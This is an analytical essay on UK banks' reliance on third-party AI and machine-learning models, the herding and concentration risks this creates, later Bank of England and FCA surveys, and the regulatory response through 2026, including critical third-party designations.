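Monitoring has not necessarily declined since 2024, because the 88% concerns the measures firms use, and a firm can calculate accuracy without monitoring it continuously. The 2026 figure also doesn't show which systems go unmonitored. A lack of monitoring would matter far more for a model that sets credit limits than for a tool that summarises meetings.

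## Outside suppliers, shared models and the regulators' response

In the 2020 survey, smaller UK banks said Covid had a "positive" effect on their use of every kind of outside service, from financial data to servers. The effect was largest for data collection and for the testing and validation of models. Large UK banks reported a "positive" effect on platforms and infrastructure, meaning the operating systems, storage and networks that applications run on. Bholat and colleagues thought this difference made sense, since large banks generally have stronger in-house data and analytical teams.

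The title of the chart showing these results mentions only large banks, although the text stresses small ones. This is probably a slip, but a reader who skimmed the charts would think the emphasis was on large banks. The chart also plots only the share of banks reporting a "positive" impact, so it doesn't show whether others in the same group reported a negative one.

The question mentioned only the bank's use of "third-party providers/vendors", not machine learning. Respondents knew what the survey was about, but a bank that had rented more servers so staff could work from home might still have ticked "positive" for infrastructure. This ambiguity matters most for the large banks, because infrastructure and platforms are the services Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew single out for them.

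The authors add that the results fit what they had heard from the industry, namely that small banks hoped to buy more ready-made ML tools. This is evidence of what banks plan to do, so it makes growing dependence on suppliers plausible but does not measure it.

### From an opaque model to a systemic risk

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew worry about bought-in models because the people who understand them work for the supplier. The bank's staff therefore find it harder to interpret a model and monitor its performance, and it may behave in ways they don't expect and can't explain. If many banks use the same model, they may all make the same mistake or act the same way at the same time, which economists call herding. An error that would be minor at one bank could then threaten the financial system.

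The part about interpretation is only partly convincing. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without seeing inside the model, and it has good reason to, since drift affects bought-in models as much as others. But the bank has no way to find out why the model went wrong or to repair it. A supplier with 50 customers may also notice a fault sooner than any one of them would.

In the small banks' answers, testing and validation was one of the two services with the largest "positive" effect. The article does not discuss the risk that a bank buying both a model and its validation will have nobody on its staff who can challenge either. However, an outside validator may be better than anyone a small bank could afford to hire.

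Sharing a model can endanger the banking system without increasing the risk to any single bank. Suppose ten banks each have their own credit model, and each model independently has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The table compares this with ten banks that all use one model with the same 5% chance of a fault.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks with a fault | 0.5 | 0.5 |
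| Chance that at least one bank has a fault | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that five or more banks have a fault | 0.006% | 5% |

With the shared model, the average bank is no worse off and the system has less trouble in most years, but the chance that half the banks go wrong together rises from about one in 16,000 to one in 20. If the supplier's model is better than the banks' own, with only a 2% chance of a fault, every bank gains by switching, but the chance of a joint failure is still one in 50. No bank has much reason to consider this joint risk when it chooses a supplier, so the problem is left to a central bank.

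The example exaggerates the contrast, because models that banks build separately do not fail independently. Nine of the 26 banks in the 2020 survey reported damaged models at the same time, probably because they all faced the same shock, whether or not they shared suppliers.

Bholat reported in March 2020 that Jon Danielsson, director of the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, feared a new form of conformity if firms adopted the same best-performing models and trained them on similar data. After a bad shock, the models could lead many firms to sell at once, and the combined sales could become a systemic risk.

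Danielsson's argument holds even if firms build their own models and the models work well. In-house teams at different firms could arrive at much the same model because it performs best on much the same data, and selling could be sensible for each firm when its model recommends it. Limits on outsourcing would not prevent this. But the argument applies mainly to models used to decide what a firm buys, sells or lends. A chatbot shared by many banks would not start a sell-off.

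Bholat presented this as one side of a debate. The other side was a finding by Joel Suss, a researcher at the Bank, that ML models predicted distress at UK banks more accurately than standard models. Better warnings could help supervisors act before a weak bank fails.

### Sharing a cloud is not sharing a model

The 2020 survey covered the kinds of service banks bought but not who supplied them. The small banks could have bought their models from one supplier or a dozen, so the survey is not evidence of herding or of the supplier concentration that might cause it.

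The risk also depends on what banks share. If two banks run their own credit models on the same cloud, an outage would cut off service at both, but on a normal day they would still make different lending decisions. A backup provider helps in an outage. Banks that run the same bought-in credit model on different clouds would not go down together, but they would tend to turn away the same applicants, and a backup provider would not change that.

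In 2020 the large banks' answers concerned platforms and infrastructure, where the risk is mostly a shared outage. The small banks' answers also covered models, where herding could arise. Small banks hold a small share of the system's assets, so herding among them would probably do less damage than herding among the largest banks.

### What later surveys measured

The joint surveys of 2022, 2024 and 2026 provide figures that the 2020 survey lacked. The 2022 figures, and the 2024 figures in the first and last rows, come from the Bank of England's report on the 2024 survey. The rest come from DIGIT.

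| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all AI uses | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |
| Top three model providers' share of all those named | 18% | 44% | – |

High-materiality systems are those that a firm judges would greatly affect its business or customers if they failed. In 2024, third-party systems made up about the same share of these as of all systems. By 2026, they made up a much larger share of high-materiality systems than of all systems. Based on these shares, a third-party system was about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material in 2026, up from about 1.1 times in 2024.

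The regulators' caution about comparing the joint surveys also applies here. They present the 2026 results as evidence about the firms that took part. The rise from 17% to 33% is the hardest to interpret because the 2024 survey had a wider scope and included more general-purpose tools, which most firms buy because they could not build them.

The share of the top three model providers is also easy to misread, because a company that supplies a small trial counts as much as one that supplies a bank's main lending model. In 2024 each firm listed the three providers it used most for cloud, models and data, and the regulators calculated the three most common providers' share of all the names listed. The equivalent figure for data providers rose from 25% to 33%. For cloud providers it was 73%, somewhat lower than in 2022, and in 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of reported cloud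 and computing relationships.

Banks that share a model provider do not necessarily make the same decisions. One bank may use the provider's general-purpose model to summarise complaints while another uses it to write code. In 2024 firms rated 71% of their uses of foundation models as low materiality and only 12% as high. Foundation models probably drove much of the rise in concentration from 18% to 44%, and if so, most of the increase was in work where herding would matter little.

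The business areas that relied most on third parties in 2024 were human resources (65% of uses), risk and compliance (64%) and operations and IT (56%). Risk and compliance is the most obvious of these to check for herding, because a shared risk model could lead several firms to cut the same exposures. But the herding argument depends on how often banks let the same model make the same kind of decision, and the published figures don't measure this.

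Better evidence supports the claim that firms understand bought-in models less well. In 2024, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the technologies they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. In 2026, only 24% of firms reported understanding their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on supplier assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on *Financial Times* coverage of the survey. Of the respondents, 34% named limited transparency as a constraint on buying AI from third parties.

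All of these answers are firms' self-assessments. A firm that admits to partial understanding may be more honest than one that claims full understanding, or may have looked more closely.

Bought-in AI is also cheap enough for small firms to use widely. In a global survey reported in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI and still reported high maturity in generative AI and AI agents. This fits Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew's expectation in 2020 that smaller banks would turn to off-the-shelf products, though they had very different products in mind.

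### From the Forum to the Consortium

The Bank and the FCA conceived the AI Public-Private Forum before the pandemic and launched it in October 2020, two months before the article came out. It brought together experts from finance, technology and universities for a year. At the first meeting, members discussed obstacles such as access to data, gaps in skills and the lack of standard definitions. They also debated whether firms needed practical guidance or high-level principles, a question regulators were still working on six years later.

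In 2022 the Bank and the FCA published a discussion paper on how their existing rules applied to AI and might need to change. They published the feedback the following year. Many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to the safe adoption of AI, but some raised concerns about the growing use of third-party models and data. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, describes the feedback in a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026).

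The Bank also issued principles on model risk management for banks in 2023. They apply to all models, but the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI. In October 2025 the PRA and chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises discussed how to apply the principles to AI, including explainability, independent validation and ongoing monitoring. All three are harder for a bank that did not build the model.

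In May 2025 the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Consortium, another forum for regulators and industry. Its four strands of work cover concentration, including reliance on third-party model providers; how AI could speed up contagion in financial markets; explainability in generative AI; and the spread of AI into areas such as credit assessment and trading. The article had raised several of these concerns in 2020, but so had Danielsson and others, and there is no evidence that it prompted any of this work.

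Respondents to the discussion paper had suggested that live guidance or examples of best practice would help. In October 2026 the FCA published a set of such examples, *AI in financial services*, drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its schemes for testing AI.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. Designation gives regulators direct oversight of the services that matter to the financial system. The Committee did not understand why the Treasury had been so slow to use this power.

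In the letter, dated 1 April 2026, Breeden rejected the description and listed the Bank's work at length. Much of that work consists of surveys, roundtables, discussion papers and voluntary guidance, and the 2023 principles are one of the few items that set expectations for how banks manage their models. Breeden also noted that the industry welcomed the PRA's flexible approach, but this is weak support because regulated firms have an interest in avoiding new rules.

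The Bank's stronger argument is that rules for a particular technology go out of date quickly. If it had written rules in 2020 for the ML models of that time, they might have fitted generative AI badly. This is a good reason not to write detailed AI rules, but it depends on regulators noticing a new risk early enough to act. Breeden herself wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

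The government was also pressing the Bank to encourage adoption. In January 2026 it asked the Bank and the PRA to publish a plan to enable safe AI innovation and to report each year on how their supervision supported it, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). A regulator that must both support adoption and guard against its risks has some incentive to present monitoring as if it were action.

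The Committee had a point about critical third parties, since the Treasury had designated none by April. It named the first four in July: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, explained in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* that so many firms depend on these companies that one breakdown could spread through the whole sector.

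The Treasury designated five more critical third parties on 17 November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. BlackRock's Aladdin, a platform that many institutions use to manage investments, is closer than a cloud service to the shared model that Bholat and colleagues worried about. But none of the nine designated firms is mainly a developer of AI models, so the Treasury has met the Committee's request for cloud providers more fully than its request for AI providers. The oversight concerns the resilience of specific services, but even a reliable model can lead every firm that uses it to sell at once.

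Breeden agreed that stress testing could be useful but did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test. The Bank was instead studying AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, and working with foreign counterparts on simulations to examine when AI agents would herd. In one of these, Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements had AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This is a direct way to examine Danielsson's argument, though simulated markets may leave out whatever makes real traders disagree.

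### The November 2026 assessment

The latest official assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the system as a whole, says advances in AI are deepening the connections between financial firms "through common technologies and providers", and warns that common dependencies can make disruption worse.

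Its concern about herding has moved from models that advise people to agents that act for them. Business Quarter reports that agents at different institutions might respond to similar information at the same time and make markets more volatile. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended, which was also Danielsson's point about models.

The Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, and the 2026 joint survey supports this. No more than 9% of responding firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网.

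If many customers had AI agents that moved their savings whenever a rival paid more or their bank looked weak, the bank could lose deposits faster than it or its regulators could respond. Rules on a bank's own models and suppliers would not prevent this, because the agents would belong to its customers. Some institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. The Committee considers it unsettled who should pay when an agent's transaction goes wrong.
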